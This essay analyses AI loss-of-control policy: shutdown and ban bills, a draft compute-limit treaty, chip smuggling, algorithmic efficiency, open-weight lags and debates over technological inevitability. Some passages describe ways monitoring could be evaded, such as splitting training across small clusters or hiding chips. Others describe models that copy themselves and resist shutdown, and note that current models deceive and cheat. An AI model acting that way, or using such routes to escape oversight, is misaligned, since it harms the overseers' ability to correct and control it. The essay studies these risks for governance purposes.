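Congress has two bills before it that directly address loss of control. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, is about shutting AI systems down, as its name suggests. The other, from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would ban superintelligence. If they are not enacted by 3 January 2027, when the newly elected members take their seats, both bills will expire and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

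The coming Democratic majorities improve the chances of a vote, but a bill also needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, binding federal rules need either his support or that of many Republicans. Senator Paul has already shown that one senator can block the fastest route through the Senate.

The bills would act at different times, because a ban applies before a superintelligence exists and an off switch is useful only once there is a system to shut down. In *AI 2027* the government and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres in August, two months before the committee votes. The system doesn't save anyone in the worse ending, because people can't agree that the evidence justifies using it. A legal off switch would therefore be much more useful if the law also specified what evidence justifies using it and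 who judges that evidence.

On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. So far this is a request that no country has to act on. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all the persuading. A year is also very short for such an agreement, since the 1987 missile treaty took six years.

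### What the list adds up to

The table collects these decisions. Dates from the two scenarios are dates in a story, not forecasts.

| Decision | Who decides | When | What it changes | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the AI Kill Switch Act | Congress and the president | By 3 January 2027, or later if sponsors reintroduce it | How easily people can shut an AI system down | Yes, by another law |
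| Ban superintelligence | Congress and the president | The same | Whether American companies may build it | Yes, by another law |
| Agree on a global framework | UN member states | By November 2027 | Whether countries share rules and oversight | Yes, countries can leave |
| Require a wait after each much stronger model | Congress and the president | Before the next such model | Time for testing, 60 to 90 days each | Yes, by another law |
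| Let AI train its successors | Company leaders | 2027 to 2030 | Whether people still direct the research | Only while people can check and stop the successors |
| Keep using a suspect model | A committee of ten | October 2027 (story) | Whose goals the next model has | For about two months |
| Refuse a Chinese offer to pause | The US president | November 2027 (story) | Whether America can slow down without falling behind | For about a month |
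| Make a deal with China | The two governments | 2029 (story) | Delays superintelligence by ten years | Yes, and the plan prepares for it |
| Raise a shared limit on capability | Companies (OpenAI) or the two governments (*AI 2040*) | Repeatedly | How capable the next models may be | Only if someone can withdraw the stronger models |
| Stop at the level of human experts | The two governments | Mid-2030s (story) | Time for safety research | Yes |
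| Give AIs the final say over nuclear weapons | Governments | About 2040 (story) | Whether people can still overrule AIs by force | Probably not |

Five of the eleven decisions are about whether to allow AI more capable than today's: the ban, the wait, the training of successors, the shared limit and the stop at expert level. Kokotajlo's group, Anthropic, OpenAI and the sponsors of the ban all arrive at that question. Three more decisions concern agreements between countries, and two concern shutting down an existing system.

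This agreement carries some weight because these people want very different things. Sanders and Casar want a ban, Amodei opposes even a pause, and Altman runs a company that could lose a lot of money from either. But their views aren't independent. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Amodei led research there before co-founding Anthropic, and they have been reading and answering one another for years. People with other worries, such as job losses, would make a different list.

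Very few people control most of these decisions. A US president has a part in at least six of them and could block several alone. The leaders of a handful of companies decide how far AI takes over their research. In *AI 2027*, apart from Chinese spies, only about 200 employees and 50 government officials know in early 2027 what OpenBrain's best model can do, and ten committee members cast the vote in October. The UN framework involves the most decision-makers, with 193 member states, but has the least power over the companies. So the fewest people control the decisions with the quickest effects, which is a reason to worry about who they are and what they know. Having so few decision-makers could also make steering easier, since persuading two members of a committee takes less work than persuading a nation.

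The number eleven means little by itself because it depends on how decisions are counted. Plan A counts as four or five decisions in the table, nine in the numbered list and thousands in Kokotajlo's comparison with the war. A law that imposes a wait is one decision for Congress, but it creates another each time a company finishes a much stronger model. If the two governments reviewed their shared limit twice a year from 2031 to 2035, that row alone would contain ten decisions.

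Dividing a plan into more steps doesn't change its odds either. Suppose Plan A requires all nine steps and has a 5–20% chance of happening. Each step then has to go right 72–84% of the time on average, given that the earlier ones did. If we split every step in two, each of the 18 steps has to go right 85–91% of the time, so each looks easier, but the plan still has a 5–20% chance of happening.

The scenarios are also weak evidence that there will be only a small number of decisions, because a story needs few branches to be readable. Ten choices between two options would produce 1,024 endings, too many to write or read. *AI 2027* has one fork with two endings, although many other branches were explored during its development. Its single vote in October 2027 therefore reflects what fits in a story much more than how many chances people would really have. The scenarios are better at showing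 how one choice limits the next. For example, a company that made its models' thoughts unreadable in March had only suspicions to vote on in October.

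## Which options close for good, and what keeping them open is worth

Some choices can be reversed, such as OpenBrain's switch to unreadable reasoning in *AI 2027*, so the third fatalist premise, that closed options do not reopen, is not always true. It may still be true of other options that matter more.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) covers one of these options, governments' ability to restrain AI development if they conclude it has become too dangerous. Peter Barnett, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, lists fifteen ways governments could lose this ability. He rates five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible.

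MIRI wants AI development to stop, and its earlier report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), favours a worldwide halt that could last decades. Because the report finds too little political support for a halt today, it recommends that governments keep one possible. As a MIRI researcher, Barnett has reason to see that option as both valuable and endangered, and Barnett's ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The best check on them is data from people who don't share MIRI's aims, much of which comes from Epoch AI.

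### The restraint in question

Barnett's model of restraint is a draft treaty he helped write, set out by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is based on the difference between training an AI model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide, but running the finished model takes only a few. Governments therefore have their best chance of control before a dangerous model exists.

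The main tool is a training compute threshold, a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train one model. The draft has these main rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the training.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s outside a monitored data centre. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
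- Governments track new chips from the factory so that they don't disappear on the way to monitored sites.
- Governments restrict research that would make AI more capable in general or help people get round the other rules.
- The United States and China lead the agreement, inspect each other and bring in other countries.

People could go on using existing models, which would make the treaty much easier to accept, but its limits on training are strict. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, 500 times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods keep increasing what a given amount of training can achieve.

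If an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the level that requires approval and two years to reach the level that is banned. A small group could therefore break the approval rule unnoticed in an ordinary office, but would find the ban much harder to break.

The treaty also needs many members. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

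Barnett points out that governments would need much the same monitoring if they only wanted to slow AI down or require certain safety methods. Monitoring matters less for rules that rely on legal liability or companies' own reports. A government that lost track of the chips would still have some influence over AI companies but could no longer be sure that nobody was training a forbidden model.

### Fifteen ways to lose it

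The table sorts Barnett's fifteen pathways by his four groups and three ratings.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Defeating the monitoring of chips |
| Training limits | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that improve when they run for longer | Training spread over many small clusters; failure of research restrictions | |
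| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Everything in the first column is information, either a method people have learned or a file they can copy. Barnett rates hardware and politics as easier to repair because chips stay in a particular place and governments change their minds.

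A problem can have permanent results even if it is later fixed. According to Barnett, eight of the other fourteen pathways could lead directly to the training of a dangerous model, including a refusal to allow inspections. A state that refused inspectors this year could admit them next year, but any model it had trained in the meantime would still exist.

### Where the chips are

Most AI chips are in places that governments can find. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

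This is consistent with Barnett's warning that chips are spreading, because he is worried about the number of chips outside the big data centres, not their share. If the world's stock doubled every seven months, it grew eightfold over that period, so the amount everyone else held grew more than sixfold even as their share fell from 37% to 29%. Much of this belongs to other large companies that are easy to find. But a hidden training run needs a certain number of chips, however small their share of the world's total.

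Governments already miss many smuggled chips. The United States has banned exports of its most advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. It would be enough for 66 large training runs at once, each using 10,000 chips.

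Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 of these. The rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggled chips, a guess Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Customs records also suggest that a lot of trade goes unrecorded. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

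Barnett rates the loss of existing chips as difficult to reverse, and adds that very wide proliferation might be effectively irreversible. "Difficult" seems right for the smuggled chips in China. Selling them is legal there, and a Chinese government that wanted a treaty could order their owners to register them. American inspectors would then have to verify that the register was complete. Chips also wear out, so a hidden stock shrinks if nobody can add to it. Countries that refuse to join the treaty would be harder to deal with, as would military data centres that no government wants to open to a rival.

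New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. In May, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that additional manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Governments therefore have some time before production becomes hard to track, and they can extend that time by limiting exports of chip-making equipment.

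If somebody fooled the monitoring devices, governments could still disconnect the chips and let rivals check that the power was off, which is why Barnett calls that failure reversible. The remedy would be drastic, because people would also lose the use of existing AI models.

### How fast the training limits wear away

Better training methods reduce the computing power a developer needs to reach a given capability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 10,000/3³, or about 370, in three years, if training lasts equally long and uses the same kind of chip. At the fastest rate, one chip would be more than enough.

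The factor of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at how little computing power developers need to reach a level that others have already reached. Averaging the same data differently gave 16. The forecast for the following year was about 20, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with a range from 2 to 50. Such estimates rely on small numbers of models, and outsiders often have to guess how much computing power went into each one. The method has occasionally produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold progress in a year. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of about 1.6 when the training data and model size stay fixed.

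| Requirement falls each year by a factor of | Chips needed after 1 year | After 3 years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 6,250 | 2,440 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 3,330 | 370 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 500 | 1 or 2 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 170 | less than 1 | 1.6 |

The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. In the table, the time until 16 are enough ranges from under two years to almost fourteen, which is too wide a range to give a deadline. Starting from 100,000 chips instead of 10,000 adds only about two years at the threefold rate.

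Governments could postpone the date by lowering the limit, but would have to inspect more and more owners of small clusters. *Is a pause enforceable* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, where training runs become too small to police. In Barnett's extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough to train a dangerous model.

Some evidence supports the slower rates. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested made less than a tenfold difference, and they estimated that those they hadn't tested made less than another tenfold difference. Most of the remaining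 gain seemed to come from two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. The main one was replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, which today's language models use.

A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year, and a 100-fold gain is about 1.5-fold a year. If the big improvements mostly help big training runs, a group with a few hundred hidden chips won't get their full benefit, and limits on training would last longer than the higher rates suggest.

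But Gundlach and colleagues experimented on very small models and had to extrapolate a long way to frontier size. They also left most of the gains from better training data out of their totals, and Epoch AI thinks better data may explain most recent progress. A stronger model can supply such data. DistilBERT, an early example of a model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. But somebody has to train the stronger model first, so a halt at the frontier would probably slow down the people catching up as well.

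Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. That is right for methods already published, since nobody can erase that knowledge. Governments can still influence future progress by restricting research, although Barnett admits that such restrictions would be hard to enforce. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, which makes enforcement easier. MIRI's *Summary* of its recent papers describes more than 20 ways for states to check each other's compliance, such as reviews of training code, and recommends whistleblower protection as an easy first step. Most of these measures would work much less well once AI does the research, because inspectors can interview a few thousand scientists but not millions of copies of a model.

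The limits would also weaken if developers could spread one training run over many small clusters. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn that training across several clusters, or on machines contributed by members of a community, could be harder to detect and shut down. Barnett cites a group that trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet in 2026, using participants who didn't have to trust one another.

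Better algorithms make splitting a training run across unmonitored clusters much more useful to a cheater. A run on 10,000 chips would take 625 clusters of the largest size the treaty leaves unmonitored, and somebody would probably notice. If they cut the run to 370 chips, it would take only 24 clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he expects skilled groups might evade the providers.

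### Models that nobody can recall

The premise that closed options stay closed is most convincing for dangerous models. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help build a model that would, or be modified to do either. An AI that can take over AI research would count even if it were otherwise harmless, so by this definition the first dangerous model may be only a few years away.

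A company can delete such a model, but it can't prove to a rival government that no copy is left. The learned parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Inspectors could still contain the model by watching the developer's computers for signs that someone was running or copying it. So once the model exists, governments can never again be sure that nobody has one, and keeping the world safe from it becomes much more expensive.

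Once a developer releases a model's weights (its learned parameters) openly, anyone can copy and run the model, which makes containing it close to impossible. Barnett also considers models that could copy themselves to new servers, obtain computing power and resist shutdown. He cites a study by the research organisation RAND of last resorts, such as shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude to disable electronics on the ground, though even these might fail.

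How soon a dangerous ability would become public depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index, while its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported an eight-month lag for one leading Chinese model, which a US government centre had tested in April.

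The choice of test explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the longer figures are probably closer to the truth. British and American government testers also found another Chinese model, Kimi K3, significantly weaker at cyberattacks than the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

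If a government first learns of a dangerous ability when a leading company releases a model that has it, it currently has perhaps four to ten months before people can download a similar model. A company release or an emergency law can be completed in that time, but a law that takes as long as Dodd-Frank can't. If the lag in cyber capabilities holds, models able to repeat the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 could be available to download in early 2027. It might take somewhat longer, because Epoch AI measures the lag from released models and OpenAI hadn't released the main model in that breach.

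An irreversible release doesn't always cause irreversible harm. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, but Firefox's developers can deliver fixes sooner, and each attack stops working once users update. No such update can protect people from a new biological weapon, so governments would have to prevent the release of models that enable this kind of harm.

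A release is one of the clearest branching points in this subject because the decision to publish is final, while a decision to hold back can still be changed later.

### Political obstacles and a clock

Barnett considers most of the political obstacles easier to reverse. States that refuse inspections today might accept them if they came to fear a catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. Companies can also lose their influence, and leaders frightened enough to restrain their own industry would probably enforce the rules on others. He is less hopeful about a society that depends on AI, and about a war between the United States and China, which could end talks for years and push both sides to build stronger AI.

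Governments would have to change their minds in time, though, and an agreement may become harder to keep the longer it lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop making AI more capable but keep adding chips, so a country that secretly resumes development can move faster with every month of the pause. If the follower resumed at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stayed halted. If it resumed after two years, it would need less than six.

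The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating. The agreement stops being worthwhile when monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months, or after 25.5 months if both countries do verified safety research. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, cooperation isn't worthwhile even at the start.

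These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, and Gan calls them illustrative. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of newly sold chips doubles only about every nine months, so a real agreement might last somewhat longer. Even so, halving the cost of monitoring adds almost 13 months in this example, which shows how engineering work done years in advance could change what rivals can later agree on. The total is still well short of the five-year pause in *AI 2040*. Countries could also make the agreement last longer by limiting how many chips they add during the pause.

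### Deciding before the evidence is in

Two papers from 1974 explain why keeping an option open can be valuable in itself. When better information is coming, a calculation that uses only average values makes an irreversible choice look better than it is. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this problem for the decision whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result, which he called the irreversibility effect.

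Suppose a dam is worth 100, and the valley it would flood is worth either 40 or 140, with equal probability. On average the valley is worth 90, so building the dam looks better. But suppose a study will reveal the valley's true value in a year, and that waiting costs 5. The government can then build the dam if the valley is worth 40 and keep the valley if it is worth 140. Waiting is worth (100 + 140)/2 − 5 = 115, compared with 100 for building now.

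The gain comes entirely from learning. Without the study, the government would pay 5 to wait and know no more than before. This is a problem for Barnett, who argues that there may be no reliable sign before a point of no return. If no useful evidence ever arrived, governments would gain little from waiting. His case is strongest if evidence does arrive, but too late to start building a monitoring system from nothing. An AI company's own figures on how much of its research it has automated could be evidence of this kind, so Barnett wants governments to track AI capabilities as well as chips.

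Delay can also cause irreversible harm, since a medicine that arrives five years late can't help the people who died waiting for it. This is a strong reason not to halt AI development without good cause, but a much weaker reason to avoid preparations that let development continue.

Preparing early has its own problem, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British commission on the motor car, which thought dust from untarred roads was the most serious problem. Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

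In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) makes a similar proposal for AI. Mature risk management could take decades to develop, so Karnofsky wants companies to adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. Karnofsky wants governments to encourage this instead of imposing detailed rules or waiting. The approach suits safety tests and reporting duties, where a mistake wastes some time and money, but not a decision to publish a dangerous model, which the company can't reverse.

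### What preparation is worth

The preparations Barnett lists are fairly modest, and none would stop AI development. Governments would find existing chips, require new ones to report their location in order to work, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying it. They would also fund research on monitoring, make AI companies report capabilities and incidents, and exchange information with China.

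A government can compare the cost of preparing with its expected benefit. Preparing pays if

cost < p × d × L

Here p is the probability that restraint will be needed, d is how much preparing now reduces the chance that the option has closed by then, and L is the loss restraint would avoid.

As an example, preparing might cost $10 billion, the upper limit that Astral Codex Ten gave for the initial hardware of Plan A. The other numbers are invented. If p is 10% and preparing reduces the chance that the option closes from 60% to 55%, then d is 5 percentage points. If L is $10 trillion, about what the coronavirus pandemic cost by Soares's figure, the expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.05 × $10 trillion = $50 billion, five times the cost. Preparing would break even if p were 2%, so someone who thinks restraint will probably never be necessary could still support it.

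This assumes that governments would use the option and that it would work. They might not use it, and sometimes they might be right not to. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which is sympathetic to restraint, argues that the trade-offs could make the policies actually available not worth adopting, even while a serious risk remains. If there is a 50% chance that governments would successfully restrain AI when necessary, the benefit falls to $25 billion. A fatalist who thinks competition will always prevent restraint would put that chance near zero and see no point in preparing.

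Monitoring could also do harm. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some routes to authoritarian rule, although they think the present course creates more. Officials who know where every large cluster is and can question researchers about their work could use that power against critics or to favour one company over another. Such powers can also outlast their purpose. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. The irreversibility effect is therefore a reason for caution about both monitoring and AI.

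In the example, a 1% chance of abuse that does $2 trillion of damage would add $20 billion to the cost, bringing it to $30 billion, which is more than the $25 billion benefit. Supporters could reply that L should include human extinction, which would make the benefit enormous. But opponents could include a permanent dictatorship in the possible damage, which would make that enormous too. The comparison would then depend on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

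It is more useful to assess the measures separately. Whistleblower protection and research on monitoring devices give governments little new power, so the extra $20 billion hardly applies to them. Limiting everyone to 16 unmonitored chips, or making researchers attend interviews, gives governments a lot of power. Such measures are justified only if restraint is much more likely to be necessary, or if there are strong safeguards, such as independent courts and an expiry date that is hard to extend.

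False alarms are another drawback. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and people who warn about AI could face similar embarrassment. The proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations is especially likely to look like a false alarm, because companies have already trained many models above it without a catastrophe. If one mistaken alarm cut the chance that governments would successfully restrain AI from 50% to 25%, it would halve the value of preparing.

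Chip tracking mostly avoids this risk. Officials already need it to enforce export controls, so they can justify it with the number of smuggled chips, without predicting a catastrophe.

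## Whether competition has already settled the choices

Preparing to restrain AI is worthwhile only if somebody will actually restrain it, and fatalists think competition will prevent that. A company that slows down loses customers and researchers to one that doesn't, and a country that slows down loses its lead. If that pressure is strong enough, executives and presidents can't choose to slow down, even if they seem able to.

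### The case that the future is already written

Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. In October 2025, its founders argued in *The future of AI is already written* that people have no real choice between AI that replaces workers and AI that only helps them (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025; this is Matthew Barnett, not MIRI's Peter Barnett). They say somebody will build the replacements because they will be far more useful, so a developer can only decide whether to hurry or leave the work to others. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't stop it from reaching the valley floor.

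The essay is about jobs, not losing control of AI. But if nobody can refuse AI that does accounting, it is hard to see how anybody could refuse AI that does AI research, which may give its user a much larger advantage.

It ends with an invitation to software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. An engineer with doubts about automating all human work will find one of these jobs easier to accept if they think the work will happen anyway. That is a good reason to check the examples, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

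Some examples are inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876. The founders add that the computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

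These cases show that few inventors are indispensable. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, another company would probably build much the same models before long. The cases don't show what happens when a government holds everybody back, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Whittle.

The founders also compare societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, a monarchy and a professional army, much like Spain. They conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. Part of their evidence is weak, because they list the concept of zero among the things both societies had developed independently, but Spain got it from India by way of the Arab world.

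The founders' most important claim is that people cannot forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. They admit that the United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but point out that coal and gas could do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years. AI could raise productivity in nearly every kind of work, so the founders expect any country that refuses it to fall far behind.

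### A reply from another AI company

Luke Drago answered them point by point in *Technocalvinism*. The title refers to John Calvin, who taught that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Drago uses the word for the belief that technology follows a fixed path and that nobody is therefore to blame for speeding it up. He has a commercial interest in the debate, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person, and his essay encourages talented engineers to build that kind of AI.

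Drago argues against convergence by pointing out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport, and that the Incas loaded goods onto llamas instead of hitching the llamas to carts. Some historians think the wheel was of little use without strong draught animals. Drago rejects this because people could have pushed wheelbarrows, but he doesn't show that wheelbarrows would have been worth building on the available roads. If they weren't, the lack of wheeled transport fits the founders' view quite well. His other cases are better. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century. So an invention can be possible for well over a thousand years without spreading.

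Drago's main example of steering is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power when they couldn't compete with coal, and kept paying until they could. He exaggerates when he says renewables produce close to half of all electricity, since the world figure is about a third, but the fall in cost is real. He also mentions the Apollo programme, which reached the moon long before any market would have paid for the trip. Apollo is an odd choice, because competition with the Soviet Union drove the programme.

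Nearly all of Drago's examples involve building something sooner. They are good evidence that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, but weak evidence that rivals can agree not to build something they all want.

He is more convincing when he complains that the founders' position can't be disproved. If people give up a technology, the founders can say that it didn't offer a big enough advantage. They say this about human cloning, arguing that its advantages would take decades or centuries to appear. To make the claim testable, someone would have to judge how large a technology's advantage is before finding out whether people gave the technology up.

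### When competition does decide

Ten years earlier, the political scientist Allan Dafoe had argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that both positions can be right at different scales. A historian who studies one laboratory over a few years sees people arguing, choosing and changing their minds, but over centuries and across continents, a pattern appears that depends little on any of them.

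Dafoe attributes the pattern to military and economic competition. Societies try many arrangements. Those that adopt a technology that gives them a large advantage conquer the others, outgrow them or inspire them to copy it, and eventually few non-adopters remain. The Aztecs could do without steel until someone who had it attacked them. Cortés brought steel, guns and horses, and the empire fell within two years, though smallpox and local allies were also major causes of its fall.

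On this account, competition leaves little choice when the advantage is large, rivals can exploit it quickly and the losers don't survive, but more when a society is protected from its rivals or the advantage is small. Competition over AI looks strong, because the advantages may be enormous and the leading companies are only months apart.

This falls short of fatalism for two reasons. First, selection takes time, because competition removes a careful company only after it loses business or goes bankrupt, and the period in question may be only a few years. Second, selection favours technologies that help the people who adopt them. If a superintelligence would escape its makers' control, building one would hurt them, and competition pushes companies towards it only if they misjudge the danger or expect a rival to build it anyway.

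### What people have given up

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, collected cases of restraint in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). From the 1970s to the 2000s, for example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. She also cites human cloning and genetic changes to human embryos, which countries have mostly avoided without a binding treaty. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint is more common than people assume.

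Any count of such cases is biased in more than one direction. Weapons that governments considered but never built are far less well known than the atomic bomb, so successful restraint is easy to miss. On the other hand, a list of abandoned technologies will include many that nobody wanted much. Grace wondered whether some of the weapons on her list were just not useful. A government can also appear for years to be holding back while it runs a secret programme.

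Biological weapons show how badly an observer could be fooled. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

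The United States suspected Soviet cheating but didn't restart its own programme, and it did not lose the Cold War, though a fatalist could still cite the cheating as what happens when a country trusts its rival. The United States could withstand being cheated because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up superintelligence while its rival secretly built it might have no comparable deterrent.

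The history of nuclear weapons supports the founders' argument less than they suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. South Africa built six and dismantled them, and the world's stock has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The founders are right that the world didn't forgo the bomb, since no treaty stopped a country that wanted it badly enough and could withstand the pressure. But most countries capable of building one have decided not to, often because an ally protected them or inspectors gave them some confidence about their neighbours.

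Human cloning is a weak test, as the founders point out. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and thirty years is a short time for this technology because cloned children would take decades to grow up.

### Arrival, timing and control

The founders concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They treat this as a minor exception because they think the technology will arrive anyway. But people may need only enough of a delay to avoid being harmed by it.

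In 1945 the atomic bomb was coming no matter what any one government did, because physicists in several countries had understood the principle for years. But it still mattered a great deal that the United States, rather than Nazi Germany, had it first.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes the equivalent argument for AI. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Studying 2023 models to learn about dangerous agents would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, advocates of pacing can accept nearly everything the founders say about AGI's arrival and still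 have good reason to seek a slowdown.

Anthropic gave up a lead in 2022. It finished training its first Claude that summer but held it back for more safety tests, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race began anyway, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei suspected it was right but called it "not totally clear-cut". One small company's restraint changed which chatbot came first and perhaps delayed the race by a few months.

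| Technology | Did it arrive? | What people's choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Who had them first, how many countries have them and how many exist |
| Nuclear power | Yes | How much countries use: about two-thirds of electricity in France, under a fifth in the US, none in Germany since 2023 |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Which countries had large programmes |
| Human cloning | Not as far as anyone knows | At least a long delay |
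| Popular chatbots | Yes | Which company came first |

In each row of the table, people had some influence over things other than whether the technology arrived. How much that influence matters for AI depends on whether time and control make it safer. Someone who thinks no amount of research will make superintelligence safe will care mainly about whether it arrives, and will find little reassurance in the table.

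### The race as a game

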